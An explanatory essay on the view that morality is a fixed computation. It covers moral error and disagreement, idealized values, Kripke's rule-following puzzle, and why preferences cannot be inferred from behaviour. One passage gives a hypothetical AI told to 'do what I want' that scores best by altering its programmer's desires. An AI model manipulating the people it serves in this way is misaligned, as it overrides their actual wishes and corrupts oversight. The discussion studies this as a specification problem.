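# Moral Error and Moral Progress If Morality Is a Fixed Computation We Only Partly Know

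## What it means to call morality a fixed computation

The view that morality is a fixed computation is a theory in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what kind of property rightness is, rather than which acts are right. Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The theory holds that "right" refers to the result of a calculation. Human minds contain the description of that calculation, roughly as a pocket calculator's wiring contains the rules of addition, but nobody can write the description out, and nobody has finished the calculation.

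The theory is an attempt to explain how people can be wrong about morality. Most people today would say that the ancient peoples who enslaved their defeated enemies were making a mistake, and that later generations learned better. If morality came from a god or a law of nature, we could say that the ancients misread the law. Yudkowsky thinks that morality comes only from human minds, which makes it harder to say what the ancients were mistaken about, since they consulted their own values and acted on them. He still rejects the conclusion that values merely changed and nobody was ever wrong.

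Yudkowsky came to the subject through AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asked what goal programmers should give a very powerful machine when their own moral opinions may be wrong. He began with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting "volition". Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want after an improvement such as more knowledge or longer thought. Imagining improvements of this kind is generally called idealization. Yudkowsky wrote that to decide what he himself ought to care about, he could only take the reply his improved self would give and "call it the right answer".

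That remark grew into a theory in a series of blog posts from June to August 2008, according to *Metaethics*, an index on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts them. The main statement of the theory is Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008). Arbital, a website its makers envisioned as a successor to Wikipedia, later published an encyclopedia-style account, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*. Arbital ended in 2017, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

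### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) illustrates the idea with two pocket calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3" on the first, its circuits work on the question "What is 2 + 3?" When someone presses the same keys on the second, its circuits work on the question "What does this calculator output when someone presses these keys?" If the first calculator displays 6, it has made an error, because the answer to its question was 5 before anyone touched it. The second can't make an error, because any number it displays, even 6, is the correct answer to its question.

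Yudkowsky argues that people are like the first calculator. Someone deciding what to do is trying to answer a question closer to "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?", along with many other concerns. That question has an answer whether or not she finds it, so she can decide wrongly. If her question were "What will I decide?", any decision would be a correct answer.

A problem in machine design motivates the calculator example. Suppose a programmer tries to build an AI that will "do what I want", and it ends up scoring the world by how strongly he wants a thing and how much of it exists. Twenty units of something he wants weakly score 20 points, and thirty units of something he wants strongly score 60. If the weakly wanted thing is hard to make, the machine scores best by altering the programmer until he strongly wants something durable and easy to make, such as iron atoms,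 and then producing it in bulk. Most people recoil from this outcome, though one reader commented that it sounded fine. Yudkowsky takes the recoil as evidence that people do not call a future good merely because its inhabitants want what they have.

Another reader offered ascetics as a counterexample, since they do train themselves to want what is easy to get. A third replied that ascetics change only what they want as a means, and leave alone their terminal values, the things they value for their own sake. That seems a fair answer, but the same reader admitted that it would be very hard to test.

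### Specification and output

In this theory, a computation is an abstract procedure that turns inputs into an output. Many physical things can carry out the same computation, well or badly. A computation's specification is the compact description of the procedure, and a person can know the specification without knowing the output.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a rectangle of pebbles with 19 along one side and 103 along the other. Someone who has counted both sides has all the information she needs to work out the total, but may not yet know it. She can discover that 19 × 103 = 1957 by thinking, without looking at the pebbles again. A calculator or a count of every pebble would give the same number, because all three methods carry out the same computation.

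A short list of rules can produce an enormous output. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. A machine with six internal states and two symbols has only twelve rules. One such machine runs for about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps before it halts, and leaves about 4.6 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones on its tape. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A mathematician who is certain of all twelve rules still could not find the result by following them one step at a time.

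Moral thinking is somewhat like multiplication. Someone sees a slave being whipped and it does not strike her as wrong. That evening she imagines herself in the slave's place and concludes that it was wrong. She has observed nothing new since the afternoon. She has used a limited set of intuitions and beliefs to reach a judgment she did not already hold, and over her lifetime she will use the same set to reach many more. Yudkowsky adds that morality may resemble multiplication in this respect without resembling it in others.

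Anyone multiplying 19 by 103 can state the question, but in morality the question is hidden as well as the answer. *The Meaning of Right* describes morality as a "huge blob of a computation" that checks whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, and many other things. It also includes the arguments that would sway a person if she heard them. She uses this computation all day but couldn't write it down.

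There can be a fact about what a procedure outputs even if the person using it cannot describe the procedure. Yudkowsky imagines people whose brains automatically label any group of objects by its remainder after division by five. To them, seventeen pebbles and two pebbles would look alike, though they could not explain how and might not know any arithmetic. They would be correct to say that seventeen looks like two and not like three, and anyone who said otherwise would be mistaken. They would still be wrong to think that the likeness came from an extra physical property of the pebbles, like electric charge. On the theory, rightness is the same kind of property as this remainder.

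The example works because division by five is well defined. Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim about morality, calling its computation "more or less" stable. Moral conclusions are also harder to check. Anyone who doubts the figure of 1957 can lay out the pebbles and count them, but the only evidence for a moral conclusion is what people conclude when they think about it carefully. A defender of the theory can therefore hold that a correct answer exists without having an independent way to find it.

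### Why "fixed"

If a pill made whoever swallowed it sincerely approve of murder, almost everybody would say that murder would still not be right, even for those who had taken the pill. Arbital says that someone who has not yet taken it should not reason that, although the pill will turn her into a murderer of children, it will also make murdering children all right, and so on balance it is a great pill to take.

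The theory explains why that reasoning fails. "Right" names one particular procedure for evaluating situations, which takes into account, among many other things, whether anyone was killed. The state of the killer's brain does not change the result. After a person takes the pill, her brain runs a different procedure, and something other than morality directs her actions.

Yudkowsky makes this exact with a mathematical distinction between functions of one input and functions of two. His *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008) discusses old pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. Attractiveness depends on both the admirer and the one admired, but the illustrator treats it as a property of the woman alone and so assumes that the monster must find her attractive. Fixing the admirer leaves a function of one input, such as attractiveness by this illustrator's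 standards, which gives a definite result for any woman or monster. If "right" took two inputs, a person and an act, the pill could make murder right by changing the first input. Yudkowsky uses "right" as a function of one input. The speaker's actual mind determines which function the word refers to, so imagining the speaker with a different mind doesn't change the result.

For the same reason, he rejected a summary the philosopher Toby Ord had offered in the comments, that "I should do this" means "I would try to do this if I were fully informed". Ord's formula seems to permit murder for the person who has swallowed the pill, since she might still want to kill even if she were fully informed. Some philosophers have suggested that Yudkowsky is describing rigid designation, the way a proper name picks out the same individual in every imaginable situation. Yudkowsky's *By Which It May Be Judged*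 (2012) resists the label because he cares about what the word "fair" refers to, not about the word. This disagreement is about the theory of language, and the pill test gives the same result on either view.

People can change their minds about morality even if it is a fixed computation. Ord asked Yudkowsky to consider Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments, and to say what question she is asking when she asks what she should do. Yudkowsky replied, in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, that her starting point includes both her present concern for herself and her responsiveness to those arguments, and that "should" ordinarily refers to where the two together lead. Mary's opinions about what she should do can therefore change a great deal while what "should" refers to stays the same. A change caused by a pill would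 not count as movement toward it, because a pill is not an argument.

### Six apples

Arbital defends the claim that rightness is real but not part of the physical world with the example of six apples on a table. There are six apples even though none of them has a tag with a "6" on it. We get the number by applying a procedure, counting, to a physical state of affairs.

Arbital then lists the ordinary beliefs about morality that a theory ought to keep, and finds that the number of apples on a table behaves in the same way. People can be wrong about the number of apples, just as they can be wrong about whether an act is right. There are six apples even when nobody is in the room, and an uneven division of a pie can be unfair even if none of the people eating it has noticed. People recount and correct themselves, and they also learn more about what is right. A pill that made someone see seven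 apples would not put another apple on the table. A person who counts badly and is thoroughly confused about the nature of numbers can still be sure that the number of apples is not a paperclip. Moral confusion has limits too, since hardly anyone is so unsure of what matters as to think it might consist solely of making paperclips.

An earlier version of the example, in Yudkowsky's *Mixed Reference* (2012), shows how logic and fact combine. A table has one pile of two apples and another of three, and the product of the two numbers is six. There are only five apples, so six is not a count of anything on the table. Yet the statement that the product is six is not pure mathematics, because anyone could make it false by eating an apple. A moral judgment likewise depends partly on what happened and partly on the function. If three people find an unclaimed pie at the same moment, fairness in this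 simple case amounts to dividing by three. Each person's fair share is a third, even if one of them insists that fairness means getting the whole pie.

*By Which It May Be Judged* argues that the function belongs to logic by appealing to what people cannot imagine. Even if a great stone tablet of morality existed, nobody could make it good to slaughter babies by carving new words on it or altering any other physical object. Yudkowsky concludes that rightness is not a physical thing. The argument starts from an intuition, so it will not persuade a reader who thinks morality is a convention that people could rewrite. It also leaves open which logical function rightness is, and nobody has anything for "right" comparable to the axioms that define counting.

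Arbital formally states that, for each person at a single moment, "right" refers to a logical constant, meaning a value that logic alone settles, like a distant digit of pi that no one has computed. The constant is whatever results from extrapolating that person's mind as it is at that moment. Arbital names three approaches as the closest relatives of this view. In the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, people adjust principles and particular judgments until they fit one another. The ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton appeal to what a better-informed version of a person would want. Frank Jackson's moral functionalism defines moral terms by their role in a mature form of everyday moral thinking.

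In 2008, a reader commenting on *Morality as Fixed Computation* objected to tying "right" to the minds of particular people. The reader argued that even if there is a fact about what each person's computation yields, nobody can rank one computation above another except by the standards of one of them, which is roughly what philosophers mean by relativism. Yudkowsky grants much of this for minds in general. A machine that wanted only paperclips would be running a different function, and no moral argument would move it. The later Arbital page openly gives up the common belief that a valid moral argument should persuade anyone who understands it. *The Meaning of Right* is more optimistic about humans because their brains share one basic design, but it offers only "cause to hope" for agreement, which the definition of "right" does not guarantee.

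## How people can be wrong about their own values

If "right" refers to a calculation in the speaker's own mind, it may seem that nobody could be wrong about what is right. The philosopher Richard Chappell raised an objection of this kind in an August 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (2008). Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. Chappell held that any theory of morality must account for the fact that they disagree. As Chappell read Yudkowsky's theory, Bob's statement is true if Bob's own moral norms prohibit abortion. There is "no disputing (we may suppose)" that they do, so Sally has no reason to deny what he said. If she answers that abortion is right, meaning that her own norms permit it, she has changed the subject, and both statements can be true. Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was not analysing morality.

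In his 10 August reply, *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky rejected the assumption that nobody could dispute what Bob's morality prohibits. He argued that Bob has no direct access to the output of his own morality, so he can be wrong about it, and Sally can tell him so. Yudkowsky guessed that Chappell had pictured Bob's morality as a list of Bob's stated opinions, such as "abortion is wrong", which Bob could hardly be mistaken about. Yudkowsky meant the specification, whose output Bob can misjudge.

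This answers the objection that the theory leaves no room for error. It doesn't yet answer the objection about disagreement, because Bob could be wrong about his own calculation while Sally is talking about hers.

### Bob's mistakes

Yudkowsky describes several ways Bob could be wrong about abortion. The simplest is a factual mistake. Bob may oppose abortion because he thinks fetuses are aware of the world outside the womb. If he learned that they are not, he might change his mind about abortion, but he would still care about aware beings as much as before. The correction would change what he values as a means, but not his terminal values.

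One reader, Larry D'Anna, thought the whole abortion debate rested on a factual error, because one side was mistaken about what souls are made of. Chappell replied that D'Anna must not know the strongest arguments against abortion. D'Anna later agreed, after reading the strongest such argument he had ever seen. He still thought it was wrong, but he accepted that its error was in its moral reasoning and not only in the facts.

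Bob's moral reasoning could go wrong when he forms a general rule. Suppose he decides which beings count as persons by asking when life begins, or whether something is human. Yudkowsky imagines that Bob adopted this rule while confused about consciousness, and would never have been tempted by it if he had fully understood consciousness. With that understanding, he would state a different rule about which things are ends in themselves, so the correction changes the terminal values he professes. Yudkowsky attributes such errors to the difficulty of finding valid arguments. The example depends on a guess about how fully understanding consciousness would affect Bob's opinions. Someone may count every human being as a person for reasons unrelated to consciousness, and learning more about it might not change her mind.

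Bob may also fail to notice what is influencing him. Suppose he grew up as a Christian and has since decided that his upbringing should carry no weight in his moral thinking. When he weighs the considerations for and against abortion, his upbringing still decides the outcome. He believes he opposes abortion because of the values he now accepts, but he actually opposes it because of his upbringing.

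In a case like this, Bob's sincere report about his own morals is weak evidence of what they are. Yudkowsky says he and the economist Robin Hanson seem to disagree about how far to take Bob's word. In *Inseparably Right*, he says he would believe a reader who claimed to value human life in general, but that Hanson might ask what the reader had ever done about it.

Yudkowsky's remaining example is a false theory of what makes things right. Bob may believe that God's word determines moral truth and that the Bible records God's prohibition of abortion. Yudkowsky considers this a more general malfunction than the others, because the theory would lead Bob to adopt many other moral rules that he would not adopt if he knew the truth about the universe. A religious reader will not accept this example as neutral, because it assumes that Bob's theory is false, and could list Yudkowsky's own theory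 as the malfunction instead. The general point still applies, because anyone who holds a false theory of rightness may draw false moral conclusions from it.

A person can also know the right rule and misapply it. Yudkowsky compares this to multiplying two known numbers and getting the wrong answer. For example, a judge might believe that similar crimes deserve similar sentences, but give two similar offenders very different sentences because she is tired. She has made a mistake by her own rule, and she doesn't need a new fact or principle to correct it.

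### Bob and Sally

According to *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Bob and Sally can disagree only if it is possible for them to agree and possible for one of them to be wrong. Agreement requires that they are talking about the same thing. Bob's mistakes show that one of them can be wrong. To show how they could be talking about the same thing, Yudkowsky wrote a conversation between versions of Bob and Sally who he admits are unrealistically sophisticated.

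Bob thinks that abortion is wrong and that most people ought to be persuadable of this. Sally thinks that it is right, and that most people would agree with her if they knew the facts she knows and had heard the same moral arguments. Bob concludes that they have a moral disagreement. Sally replies that they might not, because they could mean different things by "right" and "wrong", and neither can discover their full meaning by introspection. Bob answers that they can treat it as one question if their meanings are similar "up to the third decimal place", or close enough to give the same answer about abortion. Sally agrees to do so until somebody proves otherwise, and they conclude that at least one of them is mistaken.

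Bob then adds an exception for the case where their moral starting points differ so deeply that no fact or argument could bring them to agree. Then they would both be wrong to think that they meant the same thing by "right" and that they were disagreeing.

Yudkowsky offers this as an account of what people's argument about abortion amounts to, not of what they consciously think while arguing. On this account, when Bob says "Abortion is wrong" without adding "for me", he is relying on a belief that other people's moral thinking is enough like his to reach the same conclusion, and that belief could be false.

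Chappell's "we may suppose" can also be read as stipulating that, after every correction, Bob's morality really does prohibit abortion and Sally's really does permit it. Yudkowsky accepts that two such minds are possible, but says they would not disagree, because different algorithms would be directing them, as with a machine whose only goal is paperclips and one whose only goal is pencils.

Yudkowsky warns against saying that other humans don't share our moral frame of reference. In his view, even a psychopath shares it if he would choose, when fully informed, to take a pill that made him care about other people. Yudkowsky allows that some psychopaths might refuse the pill whatever anyone told them, and that it would be much harder to defend the claim that they share our morality.

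Chappell objected that two people could share every fact and argument, mean the same thing by "wrong", and still disagree about abortion. Each would be trying to match a standard outside both of their minds. Yudkowsky's theory has no such standard, so it implies that the two are talking past each other. Yudkowsky replied that Chappell may say that moral disagreement appears to exist, but may not assume beyond question that it does. Another commenter, Allan Crossman, compared the dispute to two children arguing over whether strawberry or chocolate ice cream is better. The children feel that they disagree only because they falsely believe that there is a deep fact about which is better.

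The theory therefore can't account for moral disagreements that would remain after both sides had considered every fact and argument, though it can account for the others. How much this matters depends on how many real disputes are of that kind, which we don't know because nobody has ever taken a dispute that far.

### Carlsmith's eight cases

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith collected a wider range of apparent mistakes in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which examines idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. Carlsmith finds the view attractive partly because it lets people question what they should value and get the answer wrong. He gives eight examples of people whose current attitudes seem mistaken, and three of them resemble Bob.

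Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. But Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness, built by mischievous aliens, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. He is making the factual error of believing that Doggo is conscious.

Betty feels passionately about a cause because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. She doesn't know this, and she would reject her feelings if she found out. Bob, by contrast, has already disowned his upbringing.

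Cindy is an average utilitarian, who thinks we should make average well-being as high as possible. If she knew more about the view's strange implications, she would try to increase total well-being instead. For example, in a world where everybody is in agony, adding people whose agony is slightly milder would raise the average, so an average utilitarian has to call the addition an improvement. Like Bob with his rule about persons, Cindy holds a general principle because she hasn't met an argument that would change her mind.

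The other five are harder to place among Bob's mistakes:

- Denny knows that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, would be expected to save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, or saw the effects of the gift for himself, he would want to donate.
- A boulder has trapped Ernesto, who will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He really doesn't want to, though if he could step back and think calmly he would want himself to do it.
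- Francene prefers New York to San Francisco for a vacation, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she holds a ticket to Los Angeles, she will pay to exchange it for San Francisco, pay again for New York, and pay a third time for Los Angeles. She then has the ticket she started with and has paid three fees. On reflection, she would rank New York first and Los Angeles last.
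- Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit. He thinks it permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. If he had to give up one of these beliefs, he would give up the last, although another way of resolving the conflict might cost him the suit.
- Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes that she didn't have it.

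Carlsmith argues that only Alfred is plainly making a mistake about means. Alfred wants to make a conscious puppy happy, and taking Doggo to the park does not achieve that. He is like someone who drinks petrol thinking it is gin. Once he knows the truth, he can see that he was not getting what he wanted, and nobody has to tell him to want anything else.

Correcting the others involves more than that. Betty would abandon a cause because of where her passion for it came from. Cindy would replace the standard she uses to judge everything else. Francene and Giovanni would each have to give up something they now prefer or believe, and the facts do not determine which. Correcting Harriet means putting her wish ahead of her desire. Carlsmith asks why the wish should take priority, since both "are just desires", and a desire about a desire does not obviously have more authority.

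Ernesto's and Denny's cases may be closer to Alfred's than Carlsmith allows. Ernesto presumably wants to live, and cutting off his hand is the means. Denny knows the effect of his donation only as a figure, so one could argue that he doesn't fully know it. But both already have the kind of information that Alfred lacks. A calm or vivid state of mind would change only how much that information moves them, and someone has to decide that this state of mind is the one to trust.

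Yudkowsky can say that Cindy's underlying values stayed the same and that she had described them badly. Carlsmith is less sure that she had definite values to describe. He imagines a robot, Clippy, with "maximize paperclips" written in a specific part of its design. An engineer could make Clippy better informed and more intelligent, then check that it still had the same goal. Humans have no specific part where their values are written. Their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealization is supposed to produce definite values from them. Carlsmith wonders whether idealizing subjectivism appeals to people partly because they mistake it for the familiar process of correcting errors about how to achieve their goals.

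### Who could notice

A person can find some of these errors without help. If the judge reviews her sentences, she will see that she gave two similar offenders different ones. Francene can discover that her preferences are circular by counting what she has paid. Giovanni can write down his three beliefs and see that they conflict. Harriet already feels her conflict, and Ernesto could recognize his if he calmed down. Except in the judge's case, the person learns only that something has to change and still has to decide what.

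Denny has less evidence of his mistake. He could correct himself by imagining the lives he might save, but he can't tell from his present state of mind that his imagination is falling short. He might notice only by seeing the charity's work.

Alfred will not discover the truth about Doggo by examining his own feelings, because he would feel the same if Doggo were a real puppy. He needs outside evidence, such as a look at the machinery. In a more ordinary example from Arbital, someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice, and the friend finds only lemonade in the refrigerator. The friend now knows better than the person who asked what that person would want brought back.

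People can discover a missing argument alone, since they may already know everything it relies on, but they can't tell they are missing an argument they have never heard. Cindy might think of the agony example and notice that she can't accept what her principle implies. More often, people learn such arguments from others. In another of Arbital's examples, a man who wants revenge on the Capulets, the rival family in *Romeo and Juliet*, could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilizations over time.

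Hidden influences are harder to find because Betty would have to look for them with the same faculty that misled her. She could ask herself whether she would still support the cause if Beatrice never heard about it, but she might get that wrong too. A friend who had watched her for years might know better. Arbital gives the example of a man who believes he wants to ban green shoes out of kindness. If he saw a printout of all his emotions, he would notice how bitter he is toward people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. No such printout exists, so people have to rely on their friends and on their own past behavior.

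A false theory of rightness can be hard to correct, because the person who holds it also uses it to judge objections to it. He may still notice, without anyone's help, that the theory conflicts with a judgment he is surer of. Suppose Bob believes that God's commands are what make things right. If he asks himself whether torturing a child would be right if God commanded it, and can't believe it would be, he has a reason to doubt his theory. The question won't give him that reason if he can believe it would be right, or if he is certain that God would never command it.

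Neither Bob nor Sally could discover alone that they meant different things by "wrong". They would have to argue, and a sign of the difference would be that they still disagreed after sharing every fact and argument they had. But they might also still disagree because one of them was stubborn, or because neither had yet found the argument that would settle the dispute.

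## What separates an error from a value

The examples in the last section count as mistakes only if a brain can miscalculate. When the tired judge gives two similar offenders different sentences, her neurons follow the same physical laws as when she is rested. Somebody could say that she made no mistake and values leniency more in the morning than in the afternoon. Calling the afternoon sentence an error requires a standard for what her brain should have done, which physics doesn't provide.

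### The cosmic ray

Yudkowsky's answer begins with a damaged calculator. A cosmic ray hits one of its transistors, and it displays 1959 as the product of 19 and 103 instead of 1957. Its particles still obey the laws of physics. But its user had examined it and concluded that it multiplies, so she expected its display to match other calculators and a count of 19 groups of 103 pebbles. Yudkowsky thinks "incorrect" here means only that the calculator no longer fits her model of it, because it now computes something other than multiplication.

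On this account, an error is a mismatch between a physical thing and somebody's model of it. The model is easy to find for calculators, because people build them to do arithmetic, but harder to find for the human brain, which nobody built to do ethics. One reader pointed out that natural selection "designed" humans only to make more copies of their genes.

Chappell asked what else could supply the model. Suppose Bob and Sally have to defuse a bomb, and each follows a rule called Enamuh for choosing which wire to cut. Bob says that under Enamuh they should cut the blue wire, and Sally says they should cut the brown one. Yudkowsky allows that one of them may have misapplied the rule or misjudged the wiring, or that they may be using the same name for two different rules. Chappell asked which facts about Bob and Sally determine which of these explanations is true.

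Another reader replied that the rule is whatever computation a person's brain performs when they wonder what to do. Chappell answered that this raises the same question again, because the same physical facts fit many computations. Which one we identify depends on which features of the brain we treat as part of the procedure and which we treat as noise. If Sally chooses the brown wire after a sleepless night, we could say either that she runs Bob's rule with a fault or that she runs a different rule, in which lack of sleep is an input.

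A third reader proposed a test. If Sally has miscalculated, she will correct the mistake when someone shows it to her, whereas if she has a different rule, she won't. Chappell objected that the result might depend on which correction she heard first. He also objected that the test makes it impossible to be stubbornly wrong. By this test, once a man stops listening to arguments, any contradictions in his moral beliefs become part of his true morality, which he now computes perfectly. This second objection seems decisive, because a man's refusal to listen isn't evidence that he has made no mistake.

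### A hundred calculators

Yudkowsky also addressed the practical problem of how to find the right answer when every calculator is a physical object that might be faulty. No single machine can serve as the standard, so he suggested comparing many. Suppose each of a hundred calculators has a 10% chance of error. If the errors are independent, about ninety will show the right number, and the chance that half or more go wrong on the same problem is less than one in 10²³.

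Agreement is much weaker evidence if the calculators share a fault. Suppose all hundred contain the same chip, there is a 10% chance the chip's design is bad, and nothing else goes wrong. Then the machines are either all correct or all wrong, and someone who sees a hundred of them agree still faces the same 10% chance of error as when she had looked at only one. If both kinds of fault are possible, agreement can rule out only the independent kind. With a 1% chance of a bad design, no number of agreeing calculators can make her more than about 99% sure.

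A reader used a similar case to question the comparison with morality. If ninety out of a hundred calculators added ten to every result, they would give 1967 for 19 × 103 instead of 1957. Counting pebbles would expose the fault, but ethics has no such independent check, so people would have nothing to consult that could reveal a moral bias they all shared.

Yudkowsky's hope that people would agree about morality rests on their shared brain design, but a shared design also makes shared faults more likely. Agreement is therefore good evidence against errors that vary from person to person, such as those caused by tiredness or self-interest, but poor evidence against errors that nearly everyone makes. In many ancient societies, for example, people widely agreed that slavery was acceptable.

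If every human brain "adds ten", it is also unclear why that would be a fault. The makers of the calculators meant them to multiply, but on Yudkowsky's theory morality is whatever human minds specify, and a universal bias might be part of the specification. Yudkowsky can reply that the computation includes rules for revising itself, so a universal tendency is an error if people would reject it by those rules. On this reply the standard of correctness is itself in the mind, and somebody still has to identify it.

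### Plus and quus

Chappell's challenge resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, Kripke imagines someone who has never dealt with a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. By that rule, she should have answered 5.

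All her past answers fit both rules. If she recalls telling herself to "count the two groups together", the sceptic can reinterpret those words too. The argument also works for people who have added numbers larger than 57, as most have, because the sceptic can make the two rules differ only for numbers larger than any they have added.

Dispositions include bad habits, which is a problem for Smith if she replies that she means addition because she is disposed to give sums. She always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she adds badly. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she isn't adding at all, and is performing a different operation, one without carrying, without error.

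Kripke applied the puzzle to machines in a 1984 lecture. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, thinks the lecture's most important point is that "malfunctioning" does not name a physical property. A machine malfunctions only relative to a program, much as Yudkowsky said that a person is attractive only relative to an admirer. The designer's intentions normally tell us which program to use, although *A Sceptical Paradox for Computational Artefacts* extends the sceptic's argument even to artefacts with designers. The brain has no designer, and Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, cites the philosopher Jeff Buechner's argument that natural selection can't take a designer's place. For any program that evolution might have favoured, another would have had equal survival value.

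Understanding a machine's circuits lets us predict what it will do with numbers it has never handled, but it doesn't tell us which of its actions are failures. Several of Feser's readers thought the answer was to open the machine. They have a point, since a machine built for quus would presumably need some part that checks whether a number has reached 57. But another reader described a Texas Instruments pocket calculator that displays "Error" when the numbers get too large. Its circuits are the same whether it is an adding machine that fails above 10⁹⁹ or a machine that successfully performs an operation that gives sums up to 10⁹⁹ and "Error" beyond.

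Philosophers have proposed several solutions. David Lewis argued that addition is a more natural operation than quaddition, which needs an extra clause for large numbers, and so is the better candidate for what people mean. Paul Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that a person means the operation whose results she reliably gives in normal situations, when she is not drunk or exhausted. That would explain why the tired judge made a mistake, but it doesn't obviously help with Smith, who forgets to carry even when she is wide awake. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the usual view of how physical machines compute functions, and argues that this view escapes Kripke's criticism without circularity.

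Errors are harder to identify in ethics than in arithmetic, where nobody seriously believes that people mean quus. Denny, from the last section, knows that his $10,000 could save several lives but is inclined to buy a grand piano. He may value the lives more but fail to imagine them vividly, or he may just value the piano more. Both are ordinary descriptions that his friends might give, without a strange clause like the one about 57, so Lewis's preference for natural rules doesn't settle which is correct.

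### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) stated this problem mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which researchers try to infer what people want from what they do.

They describe a person with three objects. Her policy, π, lists what she would do in every possible situation. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what she values. Her planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her intelligence along with all her biases and lapses. Her behaviour is the result of applying the planner to the reward function:

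*p*(R) = π

An observer can see only her behaviour, π. To find out what she values, the observer has to split π into *p* and R, which means deciding which parts of her behaviour express her values and which are errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Watching a person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows her policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

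Suppose Denny buys the piano. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three general ways of splitting any policy, and these give the following explanations of his purchase.

| What the planner does | Reward for buying the piano | Reward for donating | What this implies about Denny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | He wants the piano and gets it |
| Chooses the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | He would rather donate, and always does the opposite of what he wants |
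| Ignores rewards and buys the piano | 0 | 0 | He wants nothing, and buying pianos is just what he does |

The same method works for a whole life. If we assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, she counts as perfectly rational. If we then reverse the signs of both the rewards and the planner, she counts as perfectly anti-rational, though her behavior is identical. Denny's friends might prefer a fourth explanation, that he values the lives more but his imagination fails. All four explanations fit the purchase equally well.

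Anyone trying to act on Denny's behalf could serve Denny badly by choosing the wrong one of these reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who measured how far a course of action falls short of the best one available. Whatever the helper does, under some reward function the shortfall is at least half the largest possible. Denny's behaviour rules out no reward function, so it can't rule out that one.

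### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann expected readers to suggest doing the same here, and most of their paper explains why that fails. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Applying a planner to its reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three explanations in the table adds very little to the policy, so all three are among the simplest available. For example, saying that the agent does what the policy lists and values nothing takes hardly more space than the list. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

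Simplicity is also a poor way to distinguish what a person values from its exact opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the rewards in any sensible account of Denny, we get an account only a few symbols longer in which he hates everything he seems to love and pursues it by mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account is probably more complicated than the three in the table, because it has to contain a lot of information about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates this bias from a real liking for chocolate has to include the size of the bias in each case. The three simple accounts don't include this information.

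A critic replied that a sensible account could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. The critic added that similar reasoning would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, since a "law" that listed every event would fit the data too. Armstrong answered that physicists try to predict events, and that an observer can predict Denny perfectly without deciding which of his actions are mistakes. The critic seems right that the conjecture lacks a proof, but the argument from the minus sign doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible account is the shortest, its opposite is only slightly longer, so a different programming language could reverse the order.

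The theorem shows that Denny's behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to establish what he values, though there may still be a fact about what he values. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### What else could tell them apart

People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that people did not learn these assumptions by observation. This helps Yudkowsky's case, because it suggests that human minds contain a standard of error as well as a set of values, and that the standard is much the same in different people.

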